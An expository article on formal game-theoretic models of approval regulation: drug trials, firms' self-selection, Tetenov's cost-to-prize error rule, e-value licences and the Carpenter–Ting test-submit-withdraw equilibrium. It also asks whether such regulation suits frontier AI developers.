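# Approval regulation as a game between regulator and firm, and whether it fits frontier AI developers

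## What approval regulation is and how it can be studied as a game

Approval regulation requires a product to be tested before release and lets a regulator refuse release based on the results. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trials and approved it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats new aircraft designs in much the same way. Political scientists, economists and statisticians have built formal models of approval regulation since 2004, mostly with drugs in mind. More recently, several authors have proposed it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, but it is not obvious how much of the theory applies there.

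### Testing joined to a veto

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval regulation as a combination of two powers. The regulator can require a firm to test its product before going any further, and it can use the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. This second power is a veto, the legal power to refuse release. Firms follow the regulator's rules for running trials largely because they need the results to win approval, so a regulator without a veto would struggle to enforce those rules. The regulator also needs the test results, because without them it would have to guess which products to refuse.

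Approval regulation is easy to confuse with other rules that keep products off the market or reveal facts about them. Under a bare entry barrier, any firm that pays a fee or completes a procedure can enter. A city that auctions taxi permits has such a barrier, but the auction produces no information about who drives well. Under approval regulation, the firm owes the regulator a proof, as Carpenter and Ting (2004) put it in *A Theory of Approval Regulation*, and the regulator may find that proof inadequate.

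A disclosure duty alone is not approval regulation. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers of certain powerful models to report test results to the government, but it did not make release depend on those results.

Lawsuits, fines and recalls punish firms after a product has caused harm. Because these tools act only once people have used the product, Congress stopped relying on them alone for drugs in 1938, after an untested liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people. The FDA now uses both approval before sale and punishment after harm. Salvador (2024) argues in *Certified Safe* that any regulator able to force a recall also controls release in practice, since no firm wants to launch a product only to pull it. That is partly right, but a recall power alone does not require firms to produce evidence before the first sale, so the first customers bear the risk.

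### One drug application

A firm that has developed a new drug for high blood pressure has some idea from laboratory and animal studies whether the drug will work in people, but the regulator does not. The firm's private information is what it knows about its product before testing that the regulator does not, and most of what follows depends on it.

The models differ in how much the company knows. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022), the company knows exactly how good its drug is. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007), neither the company nor the regulator knows how good the drug is, but the company starts with a better estimate. The first assumption makes the arithmetic simpler, but the second is closer to drug development, where companies often find out from a trial that a compound they believed in does not work.

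Carpenter and Ting let the company move first, and it has three choices:

- It can test. A trial costs money, both sides see the result, and the company then faces the decision again.
- It can submit the drug for approval, which ends the testing and passes the move to the regulator.
- It can withdraw, which ends the game.

If the company submits, the regulator approves or refuses. By then the regulator has seen every test result, but not the private information the company started with. The company earns a profit, the prize (R), only if the regulator approves. Either way, it pays the testing cost (C) to produce the evidence and the submission cost to file the application.

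A real application takes longer and has more steps. The company runs animal studies, then a first phase of human trials for basic toxicity, then second and third phases for safety and efficacy in patients. After it files, the FDA's reviewers have six to ten months to decide. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the burden of this kind of gatekeeping comes from the experiments before filing, not the agency's decision. They also concede that the models idealise the process by making every test public, whereas real sponsors sometimes hold trial records that the regulator never sees.

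The regulator and the firm would both rather see a good drug on the market than a bad one, but they differ over the approval standard. This is the strength of evidence, or degree of belief that the product is good, at which the regulator approves. A drug that barely works may sell well enough to be worth launching, while the regulator may still not want it in pharmacies. Carpenter and Ting note that a regulator with a lower standard than the firm's own would have no reason to impose hurdles.

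The regulator can make two kinds of error. A Type I error is approving a product that should have been refused. Carpenter and Ting's example is Vioxx, an arthritis painkiller that Merck withdrew worldwide in 2004 after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An epidemiologist at the FDA put the deaths between 1999 and 2003 at 27,000 to 55,000. A Type II error is refusing, delaying or discouraging a product that should have been approved. The usual example is beta-blockers, a class of heart drugs that arrived late in America. William Wardell, a critic of the FDA, estimated that the delay to just one of them caused over 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting call the estimate plausible but say that Wardell did not use a rigorous method, and they knew of no attempt to replicate it.

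### What a passed test tells the regulator

Trials are imperfect, and two probabilities describe their accuracy. The true-pass rate, which statisticians call power, is the probability that a good product passes. The false-pass rate is the probability that a bad product passes. In Bates and colleagues' example, the true-pass rate is 80% and the false-pass rate is 5%.

Suppose that of every 100 drugs going to trial, 20 work and 80 do not. Before the trial, the regulator should be 20% confident that any given drug is good. In the trial, 16 of the good drugs and 4 of the bad ones pass. Since 16 of the 20 drugs that pass are good, the regulator should be 80% confident in a drug after seeing it pass. Of the 80 drugs that fail, only 4 are good, so after a failure its confidence should drop to 5%.

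Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, is the same count written as a formula:

P(good | pass) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 0.16 / 0.20 = 0.80

In this example, 20% of approved drugs are ineffective, even though the false-pass rate is 5%. People often confuse the two figures. How far to trust a pass depends on both the test and the mix of drugs tested, and the companies choose that mix, not the regulator.

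### Who moves first

That dependence is why approval regulation can be studied as a game, meaning a situation where each side's best choice depends on what the other does. The company decides whether to run a trial by guessing how the regulator will judge the result, and the regulator judges the result partly by considering what sort of company would have run the trial. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. Where information is private, the definition also requires beliefs to be consistent with those strategies under Bayes' rule, so the regulator cannot keep believing that many bad drugs are submitted if companies with bad drugs do not seek approval.

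Stiglitz and Weiss (1990), in *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*, divide games of this kind into two forms according to which side moves first. In signalling, the informed side moves first and does something visible and costly to show what it knows. For example, a company's managers may pay out dividends, despite the extra tax, to show that profits are high (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2001). In screening, the uninformed side moves first and sets the terms. An insurer can offer a cheap policy with a large excess and an expensive one with a small excess, then learn how carefully customers drive from the policy they choose. For a regulator, screening means setting rules under which firms with good and bad products choose differently and so reveal which they have.

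Carpenter and Ting's model is mainly a signalling model, since the company acts and the regulator then draws conclusions. In the textbook signalling game, the costly action is informative only because it shows that the sender was willing to pay for it. A clinical trial also produces data about the drug, so the regulator can learn from both the company's willingness to pay and the trial's result.

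In Bates and colleagues' screening game, the regulator announces what evidence will earn what reward, and companies decide whether to take the offer. In the latest work in that line, *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) look for rules under which a company with an ineffective product cannot expect to profit, even if it watches the data come in and chooses when to stop. Every screening model assumes commitment, which means the regulator can fix a rule in advance and keep to it even when it would later prefer not to. Carpenter and Ting's regulator cannot commit, so it does whatever looks best once a company has applied.

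### What the veto does before anyone uses it

In the example of the 100 drugs, suppose the companies behind 60 of the 80 bad ones drop them because they suspect the drugs are bad and would probably fail a trial. Now 20 good drugs and 20 bad ones go to trial. Sixteen good drugs and one bad one pass, so the probability that a drug that passes is good rises from 80% to 16 in 17, or 94%. This happens even though the trial and the approval standard are unchanged and the regulator has not yet refused any drug.

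The theory's central idea is that the veto can improve the pool of applications merely because firms expect the regulator to use it. Carpenter and Ting observed in 2007 that earlier formal work on regulatory error had taken the pool as given. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model firms' response to the regulator in statistical terms in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, and check the model against public data on drug approvals. Their regulator chooses how strong a trial result must be, knowing that the choice affects which companies take part.

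The same mechanism can also keep good drugs from patients. If the companies behind 10 of the 20 good drugs also decide not to apply, patients go without 8 drugs that would have passed. The agency will never see these Type II errors, because the companies never applied.

Besides this sorting, the veto has a second effect: it produces public evidence. *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) shows in a model that a firm facing a regulator with a higher standard than its own will reveal more about its product than it would in an unregulated market, even if the standard is the only thing they disagree about. With that information, doctors and patients in the model become more willing to try products and quicker to switch to better ones, even where regulation hardly improves the average product. The result is theoretical, and the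 paper acknowledges that it leaves out some of the costs of running such a regime.

Either effect can occur without the other. A company that has no idea whether its drug works cannot sort itself before the first trial, but the trial still generates evidence. Sorting can also happen without new evidence, when a company with a bad drug decides that a trial isn't worth the price and gives up. Anyone assessing whether approval regulation would work in a new industry therefore has to consider each effect separately. Sorting requires more of the firms, because they must already have some idea of whether their product is good.

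### Why the question arises for AI

Developers of frontier models know much more about them than governments do. Approval regulation exists to deal with this kind of gap, and several proposals in 2024 would apply it to frontier AI. Salvador's proposal is the most detailed. It borrows mainly from the FAA and requires two approvals. Any developer planning a training run above a large threshold of computing power would need authorisation to begin. The developer would need a second approval to deploy the finished model, after experiments on it had met a list of requirements drawn up during training.

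Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, posted in July 2025, describes a "release gate" as the last of four incremental steps governments could take. Regulators would authorise the deployment of potentially high-risk models based on independent tests. If the results fell short, regulators could demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, by Anna Lenhart and Sarah Myers West, in August 2024. Carpenter and Ezell are warier than Salvador. They doubt that anyone can yet define the regulated product when users can modify a model after release, or list the harms to test for, though they present these as problems that policy and research might solve.

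No US federal statute required such approval in December 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would forbid releasing an advanced model without approval. They say this would in effect write the Trump administration's existing practice into law.

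Any such law would make AI developers sort themselves, as drug companies do in the game-theoretic models, only if three assumptions hold. First, testing must be expensive enough, including the cost of delay, relative to the gain from approval that a developer with a bad model would rather not apply. Second, the veto must be credible, so that developers expect the regulator to refuse a model that fails its test even when the model is popular or the company is powerful. Third, test results must be informative. If bad models passed as often as good ones, a regulator who was 20% confident in a model before the test would still be 20% confident after it passed, and a developer with a bad model would be as likely to get approval as any other.

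## When a firm with a bad product decides not to apply

How much a test must cost to keep bad products out depends on what a firm would earn by passing it. In the simplest models, a firm knows how good its product is, cares only about its average profit, and faces a regulator that has committed to approving every product that passes. The firm therefore applies only if its chance of passing, multiplied by the profit it would earn once approved, exceeds the cost of the test.

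### The break-even condition

A firm with a bad product pays C for certain and earns R only if the product passes, so it expects a profit of:

false-pass rate × R − C

The firm stays out when this is negative, which means when false-pass rate × R is below C. A firm with a good product does the same sum with the true-pass rate, and applies when true-pass rate × R is above C. Dividing both conditions by R puts them on one line:

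false-pass rate < C/R < true-pass rate

Screening works only when C/R, the cost of testing as a share of the payoff from approval, lies between the pass rates for bad and good products. If C/R is below both rates, firms with bad products also expect to profit from applying, so they apply too. If it is above both, even a firm with a good product expects to lose money, so nobody applies.

In the example from Bates and colleagues, a trial costs $10 million and passes 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, C/R is 10%, which is inside the band between the two pass rates. For a company with an ineffective drug, a 5% chance of $100 million is worth $5 million on average, which is $5 million less than the trial costs, so the company doesn't apply. A company with an effective drug expects to gain $70 million, so it applies. Every approved drug therefore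 works, even though the trial would pass one ineffective drug in 20.

If a larger market raises the value of approval to $1 billion, while the trial's cost and accuracy stay the same, C/R falls to 1%, below the band. A company with an ineffective drug now expects to gain $40 million, so it applies. Suppose there are 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one. On average, one of the 20 passes, and the effective drug passes 80% of the time, so 56% of approved drugs (1/1.8) do not work.

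The regulator can restore screening by making it harder to pass by luck. If the false-pass rate is 0.5%, the company with an ineffective drug has a 0.5% chance of earning $1 billion. That chance is worth $5 million, so after costs the company again expects to lose $5 million.

| Prize | C/R | False-pass rate | Firm with a bad drug expects | Firm with a good drug expects | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
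| $12 million | 83% | 5% | −$9.4 million | −$0.4 million | Nobody |
| $100 million | 10% | 5% | −$5 million | +$70 million | Good only |
| $1 billion | 1% | 5% | +$40 million | +$790 million | Both |
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.5% | −$5 million | about +$450 million | Good only |

A stricter standard also fails more good drugs, an effect that the last row includes but the original example leaves out. If trial results follow a normal curve, a trial that passes 80% of effective drugs at a 5% false-pass rate will pass only about 46% of them at 0.5%. Companies with effective drugs would still apply, because 46% of $1 billion is far more than $10 million. But more than half of those drugs would fail unless the companies paid for larger trials.

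### Setting the error rate by cost and prize

Tetenov (2016) proposed this way of choosing the false-pass rate in *An economic theory of statistical testing*. He shows that a regulator can screen out every firm that knows its product is bad by committing to a test whose false-pass rate equals C/R. At exactly C/R, such a firm breaks even and, by assumption, stays out. He puts this rate at around 15% for an average late-stage drug trial. The rate is much lower for drugs with large markets. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimates 2.7% for the top tenth of drugs by sales.

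Statisticians more often set the rate at 5% or 1% by convention. One can justify 5% by assuming that approving a bad product is 19 times as harmful as refusing a good one, but that ratio need not hold for every product. Tetenov's rule instead sets the rate using two amounts of money, both of which a regulator could in principle estimate.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* (Tetenov, 2014) considers a regulator that doesn't know what share of potential products are bad and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. If firms submitted bad products regardless of the rules, this regulator would have to refuse everything, since any imperfect test approves some of them. When firms decide for themselves whether to run a trial, the rule keeps those with bad products from starting one, so the regulator can approve products that pass and still lose nothing in the worst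 case. A test stricter than C/R would be just as safe, but it would refuse more good products and deter no more bad ones.

On this view, the trial mainly serves to deter firms with bad products, and the regulator learns about the product from the firm's decision to run the trial. The rule therefore depends on the regulator committing to reject drugs that fail. If only good drugs go to trial, a failed trial is just bad luck, and the regulator would rather approve the drug anyway.

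A regulator that has some idea of the mix of good and bad products should be more lenient than C/R. If quality varies continuously, loosening the test slightly first draws in bad products that are only just worse than nothing. Approving a few of them does little harm, and every good product becomes more likely to pass. As the share of bad products among potential applicants approaches 100%, the best standard tightens towards C/R. Tetenov thinks regulators have reason to be this pessimistic, since anyone can think up, for example, thousands of worthless education reforms. It would also be hard to prove pessimistic regulators wrong, because the firms that an existing test deters never appear in the data.

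The assumption that firms know their product's quality is more troubling. Tetenov proves that the rule still works for unsure firms under certain conditions, mainly that profit does not rise faster and faster with quality. He also gives an example where it fails. A firm thinks its product has a 90% chance of being harmful and a 10% chance of being excellent. A harmful product would earn nothing even if approved, a useless one would earn 1, and an excellent one would earn 10. The trial costs 0.5, so the rule sets the false-pass rate for a useless product at 50%. The firm expects to gain about 0.34 by running the trial because its product might be excellent, but the regulator expects to be worse off. A large enough potential profit can lead firms to test products that the regulator would rather they didn't.

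C must also be the cost of each chance to pass. A firm that expects to lose money on one trial will expect to lose more by running ten and submitting the best, as long as it pays for all ten. But suppose the firm runs one $10 million trial that checks ten separate claims about an ineffective drug, each with a 5% false-pass rate, and any one of them is enough for approval. If the results are independent, at least one claim will pass about 40% of the time, so with a $100 million prize the firm expects to gain $30 million. Consistent with this arithmetic, *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, by Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, finds that the regulator should apply a stricter standard to each claim when the cost of research is fixed, but needs no correction when the cost rises in proportion to the number of claims.

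In an extreme case, the cost of trials could screen out bad products without any need for the results. Tetenov considers firms that know the quality of their products and can spend any amount on trials, in a market where better products earn more. The regulator could require each firm to spend exactly what a useless product would earn if approved, and then approve every firm that does, whatever its data show. Only firms with good products would profit from applying, so the screening would be perfect. This depends entirely on firms being certain of their products' quality.

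### Licences that grow with the evidence

Approval so far has been all or nothing. Bates and colleagues instead consider a regulator that caps how much a company may earn from its drug and raises the cap as the evidence gets stronger. They ask how high the caps can be before companies with ineffective drugs start to apply.

Their answer scores the evidence with e-values. An e-value is a number calculated from the trial data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the product is bad. It is like the payout on a $1 bet that the product is good, at odds that give no profit on average if the product is bad. A payout of $50 is strong evidence for the product, because a bad product would produce one that large at most 2% of the time.

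Suppose a licence is worth C times an e-value, E. The firm pays C for the trial and receives a licence worth C × E, so its expected profit is:

C × (average of E − 1)

If the product is bad, E averages at most 1, so the firm cannot expect to profit. Conversely, if no firm with a bad product can expect to profit from a licence, the licence is worth at most C on average when the product is bad. Its value divided by C is then never negative and averages at most 1, which makes it an e-value by definition. A licence therefore deters firms with bad products exactly when its value is C times an e-value.

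Ordinary approval is a special case. If a trial costs $10 million and a pass earns a licence worth $200 million, the licence's value divided by the trial's cost gives a score of 20 for a pass and 0 for a fail. When a bad drug has a 5% chance of passing, its average score is 1, so the score is an e-value. This is the largest prize at which the 5% test still deters firms with bad drugs. A $1 billion licence would raise the score for a pass to 100 and the average for a bad drug to 5, so the score would not be an e-value and the licence would attract bad drugs.

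*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025) gives a licence whose value rises smoothly as the p-value (P) falls. P is the probability that an ineffective drug would produce a result at least as good as the one observed. If the trial costs C, the licence is worth C/(2√P). For a $10 million trial, the company breaks even if P is 0.25, and the licence is worth $50 million if P is 0.01 and $500 million if P is 0.0001. Averaged over all the results an ineffective drug might produce, the licence is worth exactly $10 million. A licence worth C/P would have an infinite average value for an ineffective drug, because it pays far too much for rare flukes.

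Bates and colleagues prove that licences of this kind are also the best choice for a regulator that does not know the mix of firms and wants to do well in the worst case. In the worst case, nearly all the potential applicants have bad products, and if those firms can profit from a licence, the harm they do will outweigh any good. The regulator should let firms choose from every licence that passes the e-value test, since a wider choice attracts more firms with good products and still gives those with bad products no way to profit.

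Offered that choice, a company whose market is worth at most R will pick an all-or-nothing licence with a false-pass rate of exactly C/R (assuming there is only one way for a product to be bad). Self-interest leads it to Tetenov's rule without the regulator needing to know R, which is an advantage because companies usually know more about their markets than regulators do. A fixed 5% test is too lax when the prize is 50 times the cost of the trial, where the rule gives 2%, and needlessly strict when the prize is five times the cost, where the rule gives 20%.

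The regulator would still have to know C, because a firm that could overstate its costs would get too generous a licence. The regulator would also need the power to limit profits, which the FDA does not have. If a firm with a bad product would stay out when it cares only about average profit, it will also stay out when it dislikes risk, but risk aversion may also keep out some firms with good products.

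Another problem is that companies can gain by exaggerating if the licence depends on what they claim about their product before the trial. Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, shows that under one standard e-value, any company with an effective drug can raise its expected licence by claiming a larger effect. He constructs licences under which companies do best by stating the true average effect, even if they don't know how much results vary between patients. He assumes that the regulator can verify the experiment, and doubts that any contract could work if companies manipulate their data.

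### When firms choose the size of the trial

Companies also decide how many patients to enrol, which affects both the cost of a trial and its accuracy. Hossain and colleagues add this choice to the model. A company pays a fixed cost plus an amount for each patient, and it must enrol a minimum number. A product counts as good if it is at least as effective as the existing treatment. The regulator cares about Type II errors as well as Type I errors.

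Companies with bad products always choose the smallest trial allowed, because they can pass only by a fluke and flukes are more common in small trials. Companies with good products weigh the cost of extra patients against a better chance of passing. For any standard the regulator sets, companies apply only if their product's effectiveness is above some threshold, which falls as the standard loosens.

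The critical threshold is the standard at which a company whose product is exactly as good as the existing treatment would break even. If the standard is stricter, no company with a bad product applies, but some companies whose products are slightly better than the existing treatment also stay out. If it is looser, every company with a good product applies, and so do some with bad ones. The best standard is never stricter than the critical threshold, because loosening a stricter standard to that point gets more good products approved without letting in any bad ones. Whether to loosen it further depends on how the regulator weighs approving bad products against keeping out good ones, and on how many products of each quality there are. Neither factor affects the critical threshold itself.

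The threshold in this model is again Tetenov's rule. A product only as good as the existing one passes with a probability equal to the false-pass rate, however many patients take part, so its maker would run the smallest trial. The maker breaks even when the false-pass rate equals the cost of that trial divided by the prize, R. If the smallest trial costs $10 million and the prize is $100 million, the critical threshold is 10%. Under a 5% standard, a company whose drug is slightly better than the existing one might have a 7% chance of passing, so it would expect to lose $3 million and would not apply. Raising the allowed false-pass rate to 10% would lead companies like this to apply without adding Type I errors.

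A regulator that looked only at trial results might misjudge the effect of loosening a strict standard. Hossain and colleagues simulate a case where the existing treatment works 50% of the time and most new products work close to 53% of the time. Loosening the standard leads many companies with only slightly better products to apply, and these products often fail their trials. More good products therefore fail trials than before, but fewer go unapproved overall, because many of their makers previously did not apply.

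The critical threshold also falls as revenue rises, so a single standard for all drugs will be too strict for those with small markets, such as drugs for rare diseases, and too lax for blockbusters. Hossain and colleagues worry more about the drugs with small markets. They argue that an ineffective drug would rarely earn blockbuster revenue even if approved, because doctors and later safety monitoring would expose it. That is plausible, though less so when patients cannot tell whether a treatment helped.

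### How approval changes the prize

That argument drops the assumption that good and bad products earn the same prize, R, after approval. If a bad product would earn less, the break-even condition for its maker should use that smaller R, and screening becomes easier. But approval can also raise R, because people may be more willing to buy a product that a regulator has approved.

Carpenter and colleagues attribute this readiness to buy to the extra information that companies provide because of the veto. Buyers in their model use one product at a time, learn from experience how good it is, and switch when another looks better. Because switching is hard to reverse, they tend to stay with an inferior product when they know little about the alternatives. With better information, they switch sooner, and may even prefer an approved product to an unregulated one that looks slightly better at first.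 This happens even though they are not averse to risk. Better information also makes them readier to switch to cheaper products.

The model treats the regulator's decision and the market separately and does not calculate the company's profit, so any conclusion about the prize, R, is an inference. The most direct inference is that approval raises R, since more people will try an approved product. The $10 million trial with pass rates of 5% and 80% screens properly when the prize is between $12.5 million and $200 million, and raising the prize has opposite effects at the two ends of that range. If confidence in approval raises the prize for a drug with a small market from $10 million to $15 million, a company with an effective drug will now apply. If it raises the prize for another drug from $150 million to $250 million, a company with an ineffective version will also apply, because its expected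 loss of $2.5 million becomes an expected gain of $2.5 million. The test may therefore have to be stricter when the public trusts approval more.

Two effects work in the opposite direction. Buyers who switch readily will abandon a bad product sooner, which lowers the payoff from a bad product relative to a good one. If buyers switch more readily to cheaper rivals, that could also hold down prices and therefore R.

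Carpenter and colleagues note that the confidence effect also disappears if buyers think the regulator is negligent or colluding with companies. If 56% of approved drugs were useless and the public found out, approval would be worth less and C/R would rise, perhaps far enough that companies with ineffective drugs would again decide not to apply. But by then people would have been buying those drugs for some time, and companies with effective drugs would also gain less from approval.

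## Test again, submit or withdraw: the Carpenter–Ting model

Unlike the break-even models, Carpenter and Ting's 2007 game does not assume that the firm knows its product's quality or that the regulator has committed to a rule. Firms still sort themselves, but after seeing a test result rather than before the first test. The regulator's reaction to this sorting undoes part of the benefit.

### The rules of the game

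A product's quality is a number between 0 and 1. It is both the chance that the product succeeds in any one test and the profit the firm would earn from selling it, so it replaces the fixed prize, R. Nobody knows it for certain. The firm starts with an estimate, as if it had already seen n trials, with m successes if the firm is strong and m − 1 if it is weak. With n = 10 and m = 3, a strong firm expects a quality of 0.3 and a weak firm 0.2, so the private information amounts to one extra success in ten trials. The regulator knows the share of firms that are strong, p, but not whether a given firm is strong.

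The firm can run at most two public pass-or-fail tests before it must submit or withdraw. If the product is approved, the firm earns the product's quality minus what it has spent. The regulator gains the quality minus k, its approval standard, so it wants to approve only products whose expected quality is above k. The firm is willing to sell products well below that level. Carpenter and Ting keep k between m/n and (m + 1)/(n + 2), here between 0.30 and 0.333. No untested product meets that standard. A strong firm's product needs one success, even if the other test fails, while a weak firm's product needs two.

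In the worked example, k is 0.32, 30% of firms are strong, each test costs 0.002 and submission costs 0.15. If one unit is $1 billion, a test costs $2 million and submission costs $150 million.

### What the regulator believes

The regulator's estimate of a submitted product follows from Bayes' rule:

expected quality = (m − 1 + μ + successes) / (n + tests)

Here μ is the probability that the firm is strong, given the test results and its decision to submit. The earlier trials would count as m successes if the regulator were sure the firm was strong (μ = 1), and as m − 1 if it were sure the firm was weak (μ = 0).

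| Results so far | Expected quality, strong firm | Expected quality, weak firm |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| One success | 0.364 | 0.273 |
| One failure | 0.273 | 0.182 |
| One success and one failure | 0.333 | 0.250 |
| Two successes | 0.417 | 0.333 |

With a standard of 0.32, the regulator refuses any product without a success and approves any product with two, whichever firm made it. The hard case is a product with exactly one success, which the regulator would want to approve from a strong firm but not from a weak one.

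### Why the regulator must sometimes refuse at random

In an example with 1,000 firms, 300 are strong and 700 are weak. All run a first test, and 90 strong firms and 140 weak ones succeed. If all 230 submitted at once, the average quality of their products would be 0.308, below the regulator's threshold of 0.32, so it would refuse them all. If only the 90 strong firms submitted, the average would be 0.364 and the regulator would approve them all, but then every weak firm with a success would want to submit too. As long as some firms submit after one success, neither always approving nor always refusing can last.

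The solution is for both sides to be unpredictable. Just enough weak firms submit to leave the regulator indifferent between approving and refusing. The regulator then refuses just enough applications to leave the weak firms indifferent between submitting and testing again. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. The same result follows without deliberate randomness if the regulator's decisions depend on details of the review that firms cannot foresee.

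Setting the formula for the belief after one success equal to 0.32 gives μ = 0.52, because (2 + 0.52 + 1)/11 = 0.32. Strong firms must therefore make up 52% of early applications. Since all 90 strong firms submit, about 83 weak firms must also submit, which is 59% of the 140 weak firms that succeeded.

The refusal rate comes from the weak firm's choice. If it tests again, it has a 3 in 11 chance of a second success. It would then submit a product worth 0.333, which the regulator would certainly approve. After a second failure it would withdraw and save the submission cost. Testing again is therefore worth:

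3/11 × (0.333 − 0.15) − 0.002 = 0.048

Submitting at once is worth the chance of approval × 0.273 − 0.15. The two are equal when the chance of approval is 72.6%, so the regulator refuses 27.4% of early applications. Carpenter and Ting's general formula for the refusal rate, in their Proposition 1, gives the same figure:

(n − m + 1)/(n + 2) + (n + 1)/m × testing cost − (n − m + 1)/m × submission cost
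= 0.667 + 0.007 − 0.400 = 0.274

A strong firm with one success does better by submitting. Its product is worth more if approved, so submitting is worth 0.726 × 0.364 − 0.15 = 0.114. Testing again would be worth only 0.095, partly because the regulator takes a second test as a sign of weakness. If a firm succeeds once, tests again and fails, the regulator concludes that it is weak and refuses approval.

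The regulator doesn't need to refuse products at random when enough firms are strong. In this example, if at least 42% of firms were strong, the average product with one success would meet the standard, and the regulator would approve every such product.

### After a failed first test

The other 770 firms fail their first test. A strong firm that fails still expects a quality of 0.273, and success in a second test would raise that to 0.333, just above the standard, so all 210 strong firms that failed test again. A weak firm that succeeded in a second test would reach only 0.25, so it can win approval only if the regulator mistakes it for a strong one.

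By the same reasoning as before, of the 560 weak firms that failed, 60 (10.7%) test again and 500 withdraw. After the second test, about 57 strong firms and 11 weak ones have a failure followed by a success, and they all submit. The average quality of their products is again exactly 0.32, and the regulator refuses 35.6% of them. At that refusal rate, a weak firm's expected profit from a second test exactly covers the cost of the test.

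If the submission cost rises from 0.15 to 0.245, all 560 weak firms withdraw after a failure. Even if the regulator were certain to approve it, a weak firm would gain only 0.25 − 0.245 = 0.005 from submitting. Its chance of a success is 2 in 11, so the second test is worth about 0.0009 and costs 0.002. In this example, weak firms withdraw whenever the submission cost is 0.239 or more. A strong firm still finds the second test worthwhile, because approval would leave it with 0.333 − 0.245 = 0.088. The regulator therefore knows that any firm submitting after a failure and a success is strong, and approves all 57.

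Weak firms still submit 48% of early applications, because that share depends on k and not on cost. But the refusal rate falls from 27.4% to 2.1%, so many more weak products are approved.

### When nobody submits early

In the early submission equilibrium, some firms submit after a single success. The same game can also have a late submission equilibrium, in which the regulator refuses every product with only one test and no firm submits after one test. Refusing early applications then works like requiring two tests.

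In the late equilibrium, all 230 firms whose first test succeeds run a second one. Those with two successes win approval. Among those with a success and then a failure, all the strong firms and 10.7% of the weak ones submit, and the regulator refuses 40% of these submissions. Firms that fail the first test behave as they do in the early equilibrium.

Which equilibrium exists depends on k and the costs. If the average product with one success meets the standard, only the early equilibrium is possible. If it does not, the late one always exists, and the early one also exists when the submission cost exceeds the testing cost by more than m(m + 1)/((n + 1)(n + 2)). In the worked example this threshold is 0.091 and the difference in costs is 0.148, so both equilibria exist. Carpenter and Ting do not choose between them in the 2007 paper. The table gives the results for 1,000 firms.

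| | Early, submission cost 0.15 | Early, submission cost 0.245 | Late, submission cost 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 1,327 | 1,267 | 1,500 |
| Applications | 257 | 246 | 207 |
| Approvals | 185 | 242 | 156 |
| Type I errors | 67 | 81 | 14 |
| Type II errors (refusals) | 45 | 2 | 43 |

Carpenter and Ting count a decision as an error if the regulator would have decided differently had it known the firm's type. Approving a weak firm's product with only one success counts as a Type I error, even though the product may turn out well. Under this definition, a regulator that knew each firm's type and could run the tests itself would make no errors.

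The late equilibrium has far fewer Type I errors and about as many mistaken refusals. It is also slightly better for strong firms, whose initial expected profit rises from 0.043 to 0.047 because a failed second test no longer marks them as weak. Weak firms do equally well in both. The late equilibrium therefore looks better overall, but the model includes no loss from delay. The 90 strong firms that succeed on their first test have products the regulator would already approve if it knew their type, and patients have to wait for them. Carpenter and Ting count this as a Type II error of delay, which the table leaves out. Of those 90 products, 57 fail their second test, and the regulator then refuses 23 of them.

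### Who tests more, and what gets approved

Carpenter and Ting say their result sometimes reverses textbook signalling, because strong firms pay less while weaker firms must pay for more tests before they are in a position to submit. In the early equilibrium, a strong firm with one success stops testing, while 41% of weak firms in the same position test again.

That is true only of firms whose first test succeeds. After a failure, strong firms in the worked example persist and most weak ones quit, so continuing after a failed test is often the clearest sign of strength in this model. As a result, strong firms average 1.70 tests over the whole game and weak firms 1.17.

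Approved products also tend to meet the standard only on average. The regulator refuses at random only when it is indifferent between approving and refusing, so the average submitted product is then worth exactly k. Since the regulator cannot tell the applications apart, the average approved product is also worth k. After one success, the approved products are a near-even mix of strong ones worth 0.364 and weak ones worth 0.273. Only firms with two successes, or strong firms that remain after the weak ones have dropped out, bring the average above 0.32.

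This means the regulator gains little from its veto. Measured as the total amount by which approved products exceed the standard, its gain across all 1,000 firms is about 0.2 in the early equilibrium, compared with zero if it refused everything. A submission cost of 0.245 raises the gain to about 1.0, because the strong firms that recover from a failure are no longer mixed with weak ones. In their 2004 draft, Carpenter and Ting likewise concluded that a regulator would want costs high enough to make weak firms withdraw after a failure. The gain is larger still in the late equilibrium, at about 3.7. The veto's benefit is much larger compared with no regulation, since the average untested product has a quality of only 0.23.

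The firms that withdraw are those with the worst prospects. Of the 560 weak firms that fail, 500 withdraw at once. The 140 weak firms that succeed have products that fall only a little short of the standard, and 83 of them submit and 60 win approval. The regulator cannot refuse these products often enough to deter all of these firms, because then only strong firms would apply and it would want to approve every application.

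### How costs change the errors

Unlike the committed regulator in the break-even models, the regulator in this model adjusts when costs change, and that adjustment can outweigh the deterrent effect of a higher submission cost. Raising the submission cost from 0.15 to 0.245 deters every weak firm that failed from submitting, yet Type I errors rise from 67 to 81.

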